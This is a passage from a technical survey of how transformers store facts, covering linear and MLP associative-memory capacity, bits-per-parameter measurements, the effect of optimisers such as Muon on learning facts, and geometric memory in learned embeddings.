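The expression in brackets is another matrix, W′. If W′ works for the isotropic vectors, then W = Σᵥ^−½ W′ Σₖ^−½ gives the same scores for the original ones. Each problem has a solution whenever the other does, so the threshold is still d² = 2 n log n. In effect, the best matrix includes a whitening step, a change of coordinates that evens out the spread. Whitening is linear, so including it in W doesn't reduce capacity. It also leaves the rank of W unchanged, so the argument works for low-rank memories too.

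The outer-product rule has no such step. If a tenth of the 1,024 dimensions carries 90% of the keys' squared length, the typical overlap between two keys rises from 0.03 to about 0.09, and the crosstalk nearly triples. This reduces the rule's capacity several-fold, while the best matrix can still recall as many facts as before. Evidence that a model's embeddings are far from isotropic therefore counts against a capacity estimate based on the outer-product rule, but does little to undermine the claim that some matrix could store the facts.

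The argument holds only if the covariances have full rank and the embeddings are Gaussian. Full rank means that the keys and values vary at least slightly in every direction. If the keys don't vary in half of the dimensions, no change of coordinates can recover those dimensions. The Gaussian condition excludes embeddings that form clusters.

Even when both conditions hold, the threshold applies only to clean queries. In the example above, the keys' spread is about nine times smaller in the weak directions than in the strong ones, so whitening amplifies the weak directions, and any noise in them, about nine times more. If the noise in a query is equally strong in all directions, the best matrix for clean queries may make more mistakes than one that ignores the weak directions and stores fewer facts.

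## Replacing the matrix with an MLP, and random embeddings with clustered ones

The number of entries in a d × d matrix depends only on the embedding dimension d, so a linear memory can't grow unless every embedding gets longer. A transformer's MLP can grow without longer embeddings, because the hidden layer between its two matrices can have any width m. Nichani and colleagues showed how to use this layer to store far more facts at the same d.

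### Raising overlaps to a power

Their construction applies the outer-product rule to the hidden layer. The first matrix is random and turns each key into m features, one per hidden unit. The second matrix is a sum of outer products, each of a fact's value with a list of m numbers computed from its key. To compute these numbers they use a Hermite polynomial, one of a standard family for which averaging over random weights isolates a single power of the overlap between two vectors. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the output for a query k is approximately, up to a constant factor,

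the sum of (kⱼ·k)ᵖ vⱼ over all facts j.

The designer chooses the power p, and p = 1 gives the linear memory. A higher power leaves the signal at 1, because each key has length 1, but shrinks the crosstalk. In 1,024 dimensions, two random keys overlap by about 0.03, which squares to about 0.001. An unrelated fact changes a candidate's score by about 1/d in the linear memory and by about 1/d^1.5 when p = 2, so roughly d times as many facts fit before the crosstalk reaches the same level.

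In the three-capitals example, the plain rule got South Korea wrong. Squaring the overlaps between keys ties Seoul with Tokyo at 0.64 each. Cubing them gives Seoul 0.78 and Tokyo 0.51, and the rule then returns all three capitals correctly. But raising overlaps to a power reduces interference from similar subjects much less than interference from unrelated ones. Squaring an overlap of 0.8 only lowers it to 0.64, while squaring an overlap of 0.03 lowers it to 0.0009.

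The extra capacity requires more parameters, because the hidden layer needs about dᵖ units for the approximation to be accurate. Increasing p from 1 to 2 multiplies both the number of facts and the number of parameters by about d. By this argument, an MLP doesn't store more facts per parameter than a matrix does. Its advantage is that designers can add parameters without changing the embeddings.

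Nichani and colleagues proved that an MLP of width m can store n facts if md is at least n times a power of log n. The MLPs they trained by gradient descent needed md to grow only in proportion to n log n. For their one-layer transformer, they also require m to be at least about the number of facts that share the most common answer. Because this requirement is on m rather than d, it eases the problem with relations like "language", where a linear memory struggles once the number of facts with the same answer approaches d.

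Orthogonal embeddings would make such a memory much larger. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) builds one for orthogonal embeddings, and its width is three times the number of subjects times the number of answers. For 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers, that is 3 million hidden units. When embeddings overlap, the total number of parameters can be nearly proportional to the number of facts.

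### The floor, and what trained models store

MLPs also need at least n log₂ n bits, because there are nⁿ ways to assign one of n answers to each of n subjects, and each assignment needs its own setting of the weights. A million facts with a million possible answers need about 20 million bits. This minimum means that a design with a fixed number of bits per parameter can't go far below n log n parameters. Some constructions use only about √n parameters, but Nichani and colleagues point out that each of those parameters then needs about √n bits.

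Researchers have measured how close trained models come to this floor, in bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models on the biographies of up to 20 million invented people, with attributes such as birth date, university and employer. After the models saw each fact 1,000 times, they stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes and shapes. With 100 exposures, this fell to 1 bit. Rounding the weights to 8 bits caused no loss, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Models without any MLP layers also came close to 2 bits, which fits the earlier finding that attention can store facts.

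These figures are for clean data. When seven eighths of the training text was junk and the model saw each useful fact 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the drop to a factor of 2. A model trained on ordinary web text may therefore store well under 2 bits of facts per parameter.

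Later measurements gave different constants. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on random token sequences. They measured how many bits shorter the data becomes when the trained model is available to compress it, and took the maximum over datasets of different sizes. This maximum averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added only 9%.

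Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted this method to two-layer transformers that memorise random labels, and found only about 0.785 bits. They also found that memorisation time rises steeply as the dataset fills more of the model's capacity. Their fitted curve gives about 37 passes through the data at a tenth of capacity and about 3,100 at half.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model, here Qwen2.5-1.5B. This is a lower bound, because the largest dataset gave the highest reading and the measure ignores sequences that the adapter has only partly learned. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from the facts they know, puts earlier results at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Song and Ye's result is well outside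 that range, so such size estimates depend on a bits-per-parameter figure that varies with the architecture, the data and the training.

A linear memory at the threshold d² = 2 n log n holds 0.72 bits per entry, or about 1.1 at d = 1,024 with the conjectured correction. Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2 bits, which is more than a single matrix between fixed random embeddings can hold per entry. The comparison is rough because they also trained the embeddings and didn't require their models to recall every fact without error.

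Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the rule that capacity is proportional to the number of parameters. They searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could memorise n random facts, for n from 45 to 49,920. They tuned the training settings extensively and showed the models each fact up to 40,000 times. The smallest embedding dimension that worked grew only as log n, so the number of parameters outside the embedding table grew as (log n)².

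Basareh and colleagues attribute the earlier linear results to too little training and tuning. But (log n)² parameters of fixed precision can't hold n log n bits when n is large, so most of the information must be in the embedding table, which they trained with the rest of the model and which grew with the number of facts. The lower bound still applies when the table is counted. Much of the disagreement is therefore probably about which parameters to count, and we can infer little from the result about models with fixed embeddings.

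### An MLP as an outer-product memory

Nichani and colleagues proved a guarantee much weaker than what trained networks achieve. It requires about n log¹² n parameters, while the minimum is n log n. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) closed this gap in *MLPs are Hebbians*, starting from an exact identity. They write an MLP as Bφ(x), where φ(x) is the list of hidden activations and B is the second matrix. In the gated MLPs common in recent language models, φ(x) = (Ax) ⊙ σ(Gx), where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

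Take any inputs x₁ to xₙ and the MLP's outputs y₁ to yₙ for them. Let Σ be the average of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ, which records how the hidden activations vary together. Since yᵢ = Bφ(xᵢ), the average of the outer products yᵢφ(xᵢ)ᵀ is BΣ. If Σ has an inverse, multiplying by it gives back B. So the MLP's output for any input z is exactly

the average of yᵢ K(xᵢ, z) over all i, where K(x, z) = φ(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(z).

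This is an outer-product memory with whitened hidden activations as its keys. The kernel function K replaces the plain overlap between two keys. The identity supports Meng and colleagues' suggestion that an MLP's second matrix acts as a linear memory whose keys are the hidden activations.

However, the identity is weak evidence about any particular fact. The values in the formula are the MLP's own outputs, whether right or wrong, and the inputs can be anything varied enough for Σ to be invertible. The identity holds even for an untrained network. It is useful because it turns a question about MLPs into a question about which kernel K gives a strong signal and little crosstalk.

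Garcia and colleagues answer this for a simple design that fills A and G with random numbers, leaves out σ, and builds B with the outer-product rule. The kernel, averaged over the random weights, is then the squared overlap (x·z)². With m hidden units, each kernel value has a random error of about 1/√m, which is larger than the squared overlap unless m is at least about d². Real MLPs are much narrower. In GPT-2 XL, m is four times d.

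The main result follows from adding up the errors. One unrelated fact contributes about 1/√m from the kernel times 1/√d from the overlap between values. For n facts with random signs, the total is about √(n/(md)). The strongest of n competitors exceeds this by a factor of about √(log n), so the smallest margin is at least

1 − C √(n log n / (md))

for some constant C. The margin is positive when md is larger than C² n log n, so the number of parameters needed grows at the same rate as the floor. In simulations with random embeddings, this formula explained at least 97% of the variation in the smallest margin.

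The growth rate matches the minimum only if one counts parameters. Garcia and colleagues prove that the weights can be rounded, but their guarantee then requires about n log n · log d bits, log d times the minimum. The constant C is also unspecified, so one can't calculate a particular layer's capacity from the formula.

To measure capacity, they searched for the narrowest MLP that could store a random set of facts without error, in 64, 90 and 128 dimensions and with up to d² facts. Their best variant, which chooses A and G by least squares instead of at random and whitens the hidden activations, needed 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the construction of Nichani and colleagues. The theoretical guarantees differ by much more, a factor of log¹¹ n, or about 40 billion for 10,000 facts, so the proof for the earlier construction greatly understates how well it works. MLPs trained by gradient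 descent still needed 6 to 10 times fewer parameters than the best variant.

The tests also show how much capacity a hidden layer adds at a fixed embedding size. The largest set for d = 128 has 16,384 facts, while a 128 × 128 matrix could hold only one or two thousand.

### When the query is noisy

The theorems above assume that the query is exactly the stored key. In a transformer, attention supplies the query, and its weights never fall entirely on one token, so the query also contains a little of the other tokens. This noise may turn a barely positive margin negative.

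Garcia and colleagues tested this in a one-layer transformer. They trained the attention layer to find a key among random junk tokens and pass it on, and then froze it. Separately, they trained MLPs of 16 different widths to store 2,048 random facts in 128 dimensions, froze them and inserted them behind the attention layer. As the width increased, the smallest margin became positive and the MLP alone got every answer right. The whole transformer still made mistakes at that width and became reliable only at larger widths, where the smallest margin was clearly above zero.

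The noise a memory can tolerate depends on its margin and its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Garcia and colleagues prove that a transformer block can store n facts with about n log n MLP parameters if the query always stays close enough to the stored key. The permitted distance shrinks as the number of facts grows. In their experiments, the actual distance also increased with the number of junk tokens, so the condition becomes harder to meet in longer contexts.

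The training objective also matters. In a task with 16,384 books and their authors, an MLP trained only to rank the right author first had perfect accuracy on its own, but the transformer containing it reached only about 90%. Garcia and colleagues therefore trained the MLP to reproduce the author's whole value vector, and the transformer's accuracy rose above 99%. Reproducing the values seems safer inside a transformer, although aiming for the right ranking gave better results in the three-capitals example, where the queries were clean.

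Attention can also make an MLP's capacity look larger than it is. Garcia and colleagues measured capacity first on the facts the transformer was trained on, and then after replacing its MLP with one that held different facts. The first method gave 2 to 8 times as many facts for the same MLP size, probably because the attention layer had memorised some of them. For the second method to work, they had to remove the connection that carries a token's vector past the attention layer and keep two of the attention matrices fixed during training. Ordinary transformers have that connection and train those matrices, so their facts are unlikely to be confined to the MLP in the same way.

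### Crowded keys and values

In real models, embeddings often form clusters, so similar subjects have similar keys, and their answers may have similar values. Garcia and colleagues extend their margin bound to arbitrary embeddings. First writing the crosstalk as a dot product of two lists makes the extension easier to follow.

Suppose the query is Sweden, the right answer is Stockholm and the competitor is Oslo. The first list gives, for every other stored fact, how strongly the query activates it, which is the kernel value for the two keys. The second gives how much that fact's value favours Stockholm over Oslo. The crosstalk is the dot product of the two lists, which equals the length of the first times the length of the second times the cosine of the angle between them. Each of these three factors gives one statistic, and the signal gives a fourth:

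- Key crowding is the length of the first list divided by √(n/m), its typical length for random keys. It is large when a query activates many other facts.
- Value crowding is the length of the second list divided by √(n/d). It is large when many values could tip the balance between two candidates.
- Alignment is the size of the cosine divided by √(log n / n). It is large when the facts that a query activates are also the ones whose values matter most for the comparison.
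- Signal strength multiplies a key's kernel value with itself by the gap between the right value's score and a competitor's, without any crosstalk. It is close to 1 for random embeddings.

Each statistic takes the worst case over all facts and competitors. The smallest margin is then at least

C × signal − √(n log n / (md)) × key crowding × value crowding × alignment.

Because the three penalties multiply, moderate crowding can greatly increase the number of parameters needed. That number grows with the square of the ratio of the penalties' product to the signal. If each penalty is 2 and the signal stays at 1, the crosstalk is 8 times as large and the memory needs 64 times as many parameters.

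The bound can be too pessimistic for real relations, because it treats all crosstalk as harmful. If a query about Sweden also activates the fact about Norway, the crosstalk raises Oslo's score relative to Stockholm's. But if Oslo's value is closer to Stockholm's than to Tokyo's, the same crosstalk also raises Stockholm's score relative to Tokyo's, which helps. The alignment statistic ignores this difference in sign. It also combines worst cases that may come from different facts.

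To test the formula, Garcia and colleagues took random embeddings for the keys, the values or both, stretched them along one direction and rescaled them to length 1, which crowds them together. With 128 facts in 64 dimensions, the bound explained at least 95% of the variation in the smallest margin in each case. In a separate capacity test with moderate stretching, their best variant needed 4 to 8 times as many parameters as a trained MLP, about the same gap as with random embeddings. The parameter counts for the unwhitened variant and the construction of Nichani and colleagues no longer followed n log n.

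Stretching along one direction is a simple kind of crowding, and real embeddings may have many clusters of different sizes. Garcia and colleagues therefore also used vectors from Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 28 layers. They recorded the inputs and outputs of the MLP in layer 14 while the model processed Wikipedia text, and treated each input–output pair as a fact. The bound again explained at least 95% of the variation in the margin, but this test used at most 128 facts in 1,024 dimensions, where crosstalk is mild. A harder test used 512 to 16,384 facts, and the size needed for 98% recall grew as n log n. These pairs come from individual tokens in running text, so they aren't facts about subjects such as France. The test shows that the construction can work with the geometry of a real layer, but not that the layer stores its facts the same way.

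### A different construction and a better measure of crowding

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, an earlier paper from an overlapping group, reached the same growth rate with a different construction. In their MLP, an encoder maps each key to a short code, and a decoder, which is a random matrix, expands the code into a vector of d numbers that scores highest against the right value. For each number in the code, they solve a linear system with one equation per fact, which takes about 2n parameters. The code needs about log n numbers for typical random values, so the total is again about n log n parameters.

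The encoder works for almost any set of keys, however crowded, because it solves for the codes exactly. The number of parameters needed is proportional to n log n / ρ², where ρ, called decodability, depends on the values. To compute ρ, one chooses for each answer the output vector that points as directly as possible along the differences between the right value and all the others. Decodability is the smallest cosine, over all answers, between an output vector and any of these differences.

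For a fixed number of facts, ρ predicted the required size of both constructed and trained MLPs, with R² above 0.97. The largest cosine between any two values, a more familiar measure of how far embeddings are from orthogonal, had a much lower R², about 0.44 for constructed MLPs and 0.10 for trained ones. One reason is that adding the same vector to every value can make all their cosines large without changing the differences between them, and only those differences determine which candidate scores highest. High cosines between a real model's unembeddings are therefore poor evidence that it can store few facts.

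Whitening the values made the constructed MLPs up to 32 times smaller when the values were spread very unevenly. Dugan and colleagues also varied the strength of the whitening and inserted the resulting MLPs into a transformer. With stronger whitening, the MLP stored more facts, but the transformer retrieved a smaller share of them. MLPs with a larger Lipschitz constant were generally less usable. Dugan and colleagues think this is because such MLPs make the rest of the transformer harder to train. Another possible reason is that whitening amplifies noise in weak directions, as it does in a linear memory.

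The table compares the three constructions. The measured sizes are for random embeddings and error-free recall.

| Construction | Parameters proved sufficient for n facts, up to a constant | Embeddings covered by the proof | Measured size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | n log¹² n | Random, evenly spread | 5 to 150 times that of Dugan and colleagues |
| Dugan and colleagues | n log n / ρ² | Almost any keys; values with ρ above 0 | About 20 times a trained MLP |
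| Garcia and colleagues | n log n × (penalties / signal)² | Any, at the cost of the penalties | 6 to 10 times a trained MLP, for the best variant |

The number of parameters needed still grows as n log n with a nonlinear layer, with noisy queries if the noise stays small enough, and with uneven embeddings if the crowding doesn't worsen as facts are added, but the constant depends on the construction, the embeddings and the training. Even among trained transformers, measurements range from 0.785 to about 3.6 bits per parameter, so storing a million random facts could take anywhere from 5.5 to 25 million parameters. It is therefore more reasonable to estimate capacity with the growth rate from the theory and the constant from measurements on a similar model than to take both from a construction.

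Even the growth rate has a limitation, because the constructed memories all store their facts in a single MLP, with at most one attention layer before it. In pretrained models, several layers usually help process a subject, and each changes the vectors that later layers receive as keys. Garcia and colleagues leave pretrained models with many layers to future work, so researchers can't yet use their formulas to calculate how many facts a particular layer of such a model holds.

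## Checking whether training finds these memories

The capacity results show that good weights exist, but not that training finds them. Gradient descent can always find them for a single matrix with fixed embeddings and clean queries, because the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is a convex function of the matrix and so has no poor local minima. If some matrix gives every right answer the highest score, multiplying it by a growing constant drives the loss towards zero, so gradient descent with small enough steps eventually reaches perfect recall. This argument doesn't establish how long training takes or how much data it needs. It also fails once the model has to learn which token to look up, because the loss is then no longer convex.

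### Results from idealised settings

A single gradient step on a simpler loss gives the outer-product rule, so one step can produce a memory for nearly d² random facts if every fact appears equally often in the training data. With cross-entropy loss, the first step from zero weights adds up the facts' outer products, each multiplied by roughly the fact's frequency.

When embeddings are orthogonal, unequal fact frequencies do little harm. *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent* (Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti, 2024) shows that one large gradient step stores every fact in this case. Later steps only widen the margins, first for frequent facts and then for rare ones.

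With random embeddings, crosstalk from common facts can drown out a rare one. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the i-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to 1/iᵃ with a > 1, much as word frequencies fall with rank. The most common facts create crosstalk of about 1/√d, so the first training step loses any fact with a frequency well below that and stores only about d^(1/(2a)) facts. For d = 1,024 and a = 1.5, that is about 10 facts, ignoring constants and logarithms.

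Nichani and colleagues also studied how a model trains when it has to find the right tokens. In their synthetic task, a subject and a relation appear among noise tokens. They simplified the model by removing the softmax from the attention head and giving all tokens orthogonal embeddings. They proved that training with very small steps reaches zero loss from a suitable starting point. If there are many more subjects than relations, the model first goes through what they call a hallucination stage, in which it uses only the relation. For example, when asked for the capital of France, it guesses among all the capitals.

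One experiment used 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers per relation. The loss started at log 32 ≈ 3.5, because the model was guessing among all 32 answers. It then levelled off at log 8 ≈ 2.1, when the model had learned to use the relation but not the subject, before falling to zero. The model learns relations first because each one appears in a quarter of the sequences, while each subject appears in only a sixteenth. The theorem would require at least 128 subjects here, so this plateau seems to occur in more cases than the proof covers. It also appeared with ordinary softmax attention and random embeddings, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the embeddings being orthogonal.

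### Random embeddings and limited data

*Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) analysed training with both random embeddings and a finite dataset. The task has V tokens, each with its own answer. Each sequence has L random tokens, one of which carries an extra trigger vector marking it as the token to look up. The trigger stands in for earlier layers that flag the relevant word. The embeddings are random vectors in d dimensions, with d smaller than V, and the training set has N sequences. The model stores the facts either in a d × d value matrix or in an MLP of width m whose first matrix is random and fixed.

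All trainable weights start at zero, and training takes three steps:

1. A small step on the value matrix. Attention is still uniform, so this step links each answer to the average of all L tokens in its sequence.
2. A large step on the attention weights. The value matrix now contains a faint link from each token to its right answer, so the loss falls if attention shifts towards the marked token.
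3. A large step on the value matrix, which now receives mostly the marked token as its key.

The outcome depends on the second step. If attention singles out the marked token, only the easy problem of training a memory on clean queries remains. Vural and colleagues proved that accuracy approaches 100% for large V if the memory has enough capacity and

1/(VL²) ≳ 1/(N√L · d · min(d, L)) + 1/(N√(Vd) · min(d, L)) + 1/(Nd√m).

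The sign ≳ means "greater than, up to constants and powers of log V". The four terms have the following meanings:

- The left side is the signal, which measures how strongly the second step directs attention to the trigger. It is weak because each token is the marked one in only 1/V of the sequences and makes up only 1/L of the average that the model receives. The factor 1/L enters twice, once in each of the first two steps.
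- The first term on the right is gradient noise. The unmarked tokens have nothing to do with the answer, but in a finite sample some of them happen to occur with it more often than others. The first step stores these coincidences too.
- The second is mean bias. Random embeddings don't average to exactly zero, and long sequences all have nearly the same average. The first step links that average to whichever answers are slightly overrepresented in the sample. Attention then favours tokens that overlap with the average embedding, whether or not they carry the trigger.
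- The third is MLP noise, which comes from the random first matrix and shrinks as the MLP gets wider. It is absent if the model has no MLP.

Every noise term has both N and d in its denominator, so more data can make up for fewer dimensions.

For the model without an MLP, mean bias is the limiting noise term. If the context is longer than d, the condition becomes N ≳ √V · L²/d^(3/2). Training also needs about V log V sequences for every token to be marked at least once.

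With V = 10,000 tokens, the exact capacity threshold requires about 430 dimensions, and seeing every token takes about 92,000 sequences. If the unknown constants are set to 1, a model with 1,000 dimensions and contexts of 4,000 tokens needs only 51,000 sequences to overcome the mean bias, so 92,000 are enough. Doubling the context to 8,000 tokens raises the requirement to 202,000, and also reducing the dimension to 500 raises it to 572,000. Because the constants are unknown, only the ratios are meaningful. Where mean bias sets the requirement, doubling the context quadruples it and halving the dimension multiplies it by 2.8.

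Vural and colleagues also give a lower bound. Any method that learns only from noisy versions of the attention outputs at the start of training and of their products fails if N is below about V · min(1, L/d²). The bound confirms that context length, dimension and sample size affect each other, but it is far below the sufficient condition. It never exceeds V, and a learner needs more than V sequences just to see every token. In the example with 500 dimensions and contexts of 8,000 tokens, the bound is 320 sequences. A better training method might therefore do without most of the extra sequences.

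Vural and colleagues' experiments with the three-step procedure match the theory fairly well. The required number of matrix entries grew as V^2.02, close to the predicted V^2, when context length was proportional to V and N was proportional to V log V. When N grew as V^1.5 instead, the exponent fell to 1.42, compared with a predicted 1.32. They fitted these exponents at accuracies of only 10–15%, so the exponents describe when learning begins rather than when recall becomes reliable.

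Longer training removed much of the penalty for long contexts. Vural and colleagues trained the model without an MLP for 16 passes through the data, using the optimiser Adam and layer normalisation. After the first pass, the required size still grew about as fast as the three-step theory predicts. By the end, it grew almost in proportion to V, which is the best possible rate. Each batch was half the dataset, so 16 passes gave only 32 updates, far fewer than in training a language model. More data and shorter contexts still helped at every stage. The exponents in the theorem therefore describe the start of training, while the trade-off between data, dimension and context length seems to last longer.

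### The cost that orthogonal embeddings hide

In the example above, 500 dimensions can hold all 10,000 facts, while orthogonal embeddings would need 10,000 dimensions. But the overlap between embeddings that makes this possible also makes it harder for attention to find the right token.

An analysis that assumes orthogonal embeddings misses the effect of the mean bias. If all embeddings are orthogonal and have the same length, every token overlaps equally with their average. The bias then adds almost the same amount to every attention score, which has almost no effect after softmax. Random embeddings overlap with the average by different amounts, so the bias unduly raises some tokens' scores relative to others. An estimate of training data or training time that assumes orthogonality may therefore be far too low for a model with fewer dimensions than tokens.

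Overlap can also make training unstable. Cabannes and colleagues worked this out for two facts with different answers, whose keys have length 1 and cosine c. Let p₁ and p₂ be the facts' frequencies and m₁ and m₂ their margins. If the answer vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, a gradient step with learning rate η changes m₁ by

2η [p₁/(1 + e^m₁) − c p₂/(1 + e^m₂)],

and m₂ by the same expression with 1 and 2 swapped. The first term is the effect of training on the fact itself, which fades as its margin grows. The second is interference from the other fact, which lowers the margin if c is positive.

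In one of their settings, the first fact makes up 75% of the data, the keys have a cosine of 0.95 and the learning rate is 10. The margins m₁ and m₂ both start at zero. After one step, m₁ is 5.1 and m₂ is −4.6, so the model gets the rarer fact wrong, and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.16. The second step makes both margins positive, but the third makes m₂ negative again, at −2.9.

These oscillations die out, and Cabannes and colleagues prove that both margins eventually become positive at any learning rate. Large learning rates usually speed up training despite the spikes, although very large ones can delay reaching perfect accuracy. Cabannes and colleagues also saw similar spikes in small two-layer transformers, which learned faster with wider embeddings. A temporary spike in the loss is therefore weak evidence that a memory has run out of capacity.

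When a memory really is too full, minimising cross-entropy may leave more errors than necessary. Cabannes and colleagues found examples with three facts in two dimensions where the matrix with the lowest loss gets the most frequent fact wrong. By the convexity argument above, this can happen only when no matrix is correct on every query.

### Muon and gradient descent

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects how much overlap slows training. The gradient for a weight matrix is itself a matrix, and it stretches vectors more in some directions than in others. Muon, a recent optimiser used for large language models, makes the amount of stretching approximately equal in all directions before it updates the weights. This amplifies the weak directions, where rare facts have most of their influence.

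In Kim and colleagues' setting, where embeddings are random and facts appear with unequal frequencies, one Muon step stores about d^(1+1/(2a)) facts. For d = 1,024 and a = 1.5, that is about 10,000, compared with 10 for gradient descent. Muon needs a batch of about a million examples to store that many, while gradient descent stops improving once the batch reaches about 32 examples.

The advantage is largest early in training. Kim and colleagues analysed later steps under the simplifying assumption that a fact drops out of the gradient once the model has learned it. In this analysis, both optimisers approach the limit of about d² facts at similar rates. Gradient descent also caught up in their simulations, but it needed a rising learning rate that made training numerically unstable.

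Muon's first step also stores fewer facts when the keys are spread unevenly. Newton's method, which takes more compute, doesn't have this problem because its first step includes whitening. So uneven spread can change how quickly training finds the best matrix, even though it doesn't change how many facts that matrix can hold.

Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns Facts Better*, returned to the stage in which a model guesses from the relation alone. They assumed orthogonal embeddings of length 1 and very small training steps. With S subjects and R relations, gradient descent takes about √(S/R) times as long to learn the subjects as the relations, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 64 subjects and 16 relations, that is twice as long. With Muon, the two times are about equal.

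For an idealised version of Adam, the result depends on which orthogonal embeddings the model uses. With some, the subjects take up to about √R times as long to learn as the relations, and with others the model learns the subjects first. Rotating all the embeddings together can change how Adam behaves, though it makes no difference to gradient descent or Muon. A result proved for one choice of orthogonal embeddings may therefore not hold for another when the model is trained with Adam.

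Li and colleagues also trained a Pythia language model with 35 million parameters on 8,192 invented people with six attributes each. Its vocabulary is much larger than its embedding dimension, so its token embeddings can't all be orthogonal. With all three optimisers tested, the model confused people far more often than attributes. Under plain gradient descent on small batches, errors about the person barely fell before step 10,000. They fell much earlier with Muon, while the timing with AdamW, a variant of Adam, was in between. After step 30,000 all three reached similar accuracy. The model learned these facts sooner with Muon, but the experiment gives no evidence that Muon lets it store more of them.

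### Fine-tuning

Recent theory on fine-tuning still assumes orthogonal embeddings. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* analyses prompts such as "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". The model must infer the relation from the examples, then recall the answer from its weights. The MLP that stores the facts is hand-built and frozen, and fine-tuning changes only 13 numbers, which set how much attention each position gets. The training data also give the relation as an intermediate step.

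Under these conditions, the number of fine-tuning examples needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of stored facts. In the experiments, eight examples were often enough. The same attention pattern also appeared when the MLP was pretrained instead of built by hand.

The proof assumes orthogonal embeddings, so it doesn't show that so few examples are enough when the memory is crowded. Each prompt mixes the embeddings of several subjects and answers. If these overlap with the keys of other stored facts, those facts add crosstalk to the output. The results of Vural and colleagues give some reason to expect the model would then need more examples, although their task is different.

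The effect of fine-tuning on facts outside the fine-tuning data is also untested, because the MLP stays frozen. Unfreezing it would not be enough to test this, because when the keys in a linear memory are orthogonal, a gradient step on one fact doesn't affect the others. To measure this kind of forgetting, an analysis would have to let embeddings overlap and stored facts change.

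## Letting the model learn its embeddings

Most of the results so far assume that embeddings stay fixed while a matrix or an MLP learns the facts. But training a language model also changes its embeddings, so a token's embedding can hold information about the facts the token appears in. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues call this geometric memory in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2026). They found that small transformers often store facts this way even when a lookup in the weights would fit the training data equally well. Geometric memory also let the transformers answer questions that should be nearly impossible to learn with lookup alone.

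### Two ways to store the same links

Noroozizadeh and colleagues treat a set of facts as a graph. Each entity is a node, and a link joins two entities that occur together in the training data. Given an entity u, the model must assign a high score to every entity v linked to it. If eᵤ and eᵥ are their embeddings, the two kinds of storage look like this in their simplest form:

| | Lookup | Geometric memory |
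|---|---|---|
| Score of v given u | eᵥᵀ W eᵤ | eᵥ · eᵤ |
| Where the links are | In W, the sum of eᵥeᵤᵀ over all links | In the embeddings |
| Embeddings | Random or orthogonal | Arranged to match the graph |
| Score of two entities that never occur together | Close to zero | Lower the more steps lie between them |

The lookup column is the linear associative memory described in the earlier sections. Suppose a railway line has four stations, A, B, C and D, and the training data only link neighbouring stations. A lookup with orthogonal embeddings gives B a score of 1 when the query is A, and gives C and D a score of 0. A geometric memory could instead represent the stations as arrows of length 1, each turned about 37° from the last. Every pair of neighbours scores 0.8, A and C score 0.28, and A and D score −0.35. A and D never appear together in the training data, but their score still reflects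 that they are far apart.

In this example every station scores highest with itself, so a network that stores links this way must also suppress the queried station's own score. Besides the dot product in the table, the full definition of geometric memory includes embeddings from which only a trained probe can read the longer distances, and structured vectors that first appear in a later layer.

### A task that should defeat lookup

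Noroozizadeh and colleagues compared the two accounts on path-star graphs, in which thousands of separate paths of equal length lead out from one root. In some training examples, the model gets a node and must predict a neighbour, and these examples cover every link in the graph. In others, it gets the last node of a path, called its leaf, and must predict the whole path from the root. These cover 75% of the paths, and the model is tested on the remaining 25%.

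The first node after the root is the hardest to predict, because the model must choose among thousands of candidates. After that, each node has only one continuation. With lookup alone, the model would have to trace the path back from the leaf to the root, one node at a time, before producing any output. If training only scores the final answer, a network that has learned some of these steps does no better than one that guesses, so gradient descent gets no signal from partial progress. The number of possible combinations of steps grows exponentially with the length of the path, and the time needed to find the right one should grow with it. This is only an intuition, since nobody has proved that this particular task is hard.

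Transformers nevertheless learned it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained some of them on only the links and the first node, so later parts of the path couldn't help. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, accuracy on unseen paths was as high as 100%, though lower on some graphs. Guessing would be right once in several thousand tries. Mamba, a sequence model that doesn't use attention, also succeeded. A transformer with frozen random embeddings still failed after 50,000 passes through the data, whereas the ordinary one began to improve within a few thousand. This failure is only preliminary evidence against lookup, because another training setup might work.

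The model succeeded because training had moved the embeddings of nodes on the same path closer together. It only needed to pick the neighbour of the root that best matched the leaf, which takes one step instead of many. The largest graphs had 10,000 paths and the embeddings had at most 784 dimensions, so the directions of different paths couldn't all be orthogonal. Most paths were probably still nearly orthogonal to each other, but nodes on the same path no longer were.

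The result depends on some details of training. On the large graphs, the model did poorly unless it saw each link in both directions rather than only forward. Interleaving the link examples with the path-finding examples also mattered. When the model learned all the links first and practised finding paths afterwards, its accuracy rose high but soon collapsed.

### Why a geometry forms

The geometry also appeared in models trained only on links, so training on paths cannot be the full explanation. Noroozizadeh and colleagues considered three other explanations and found evidence against each.

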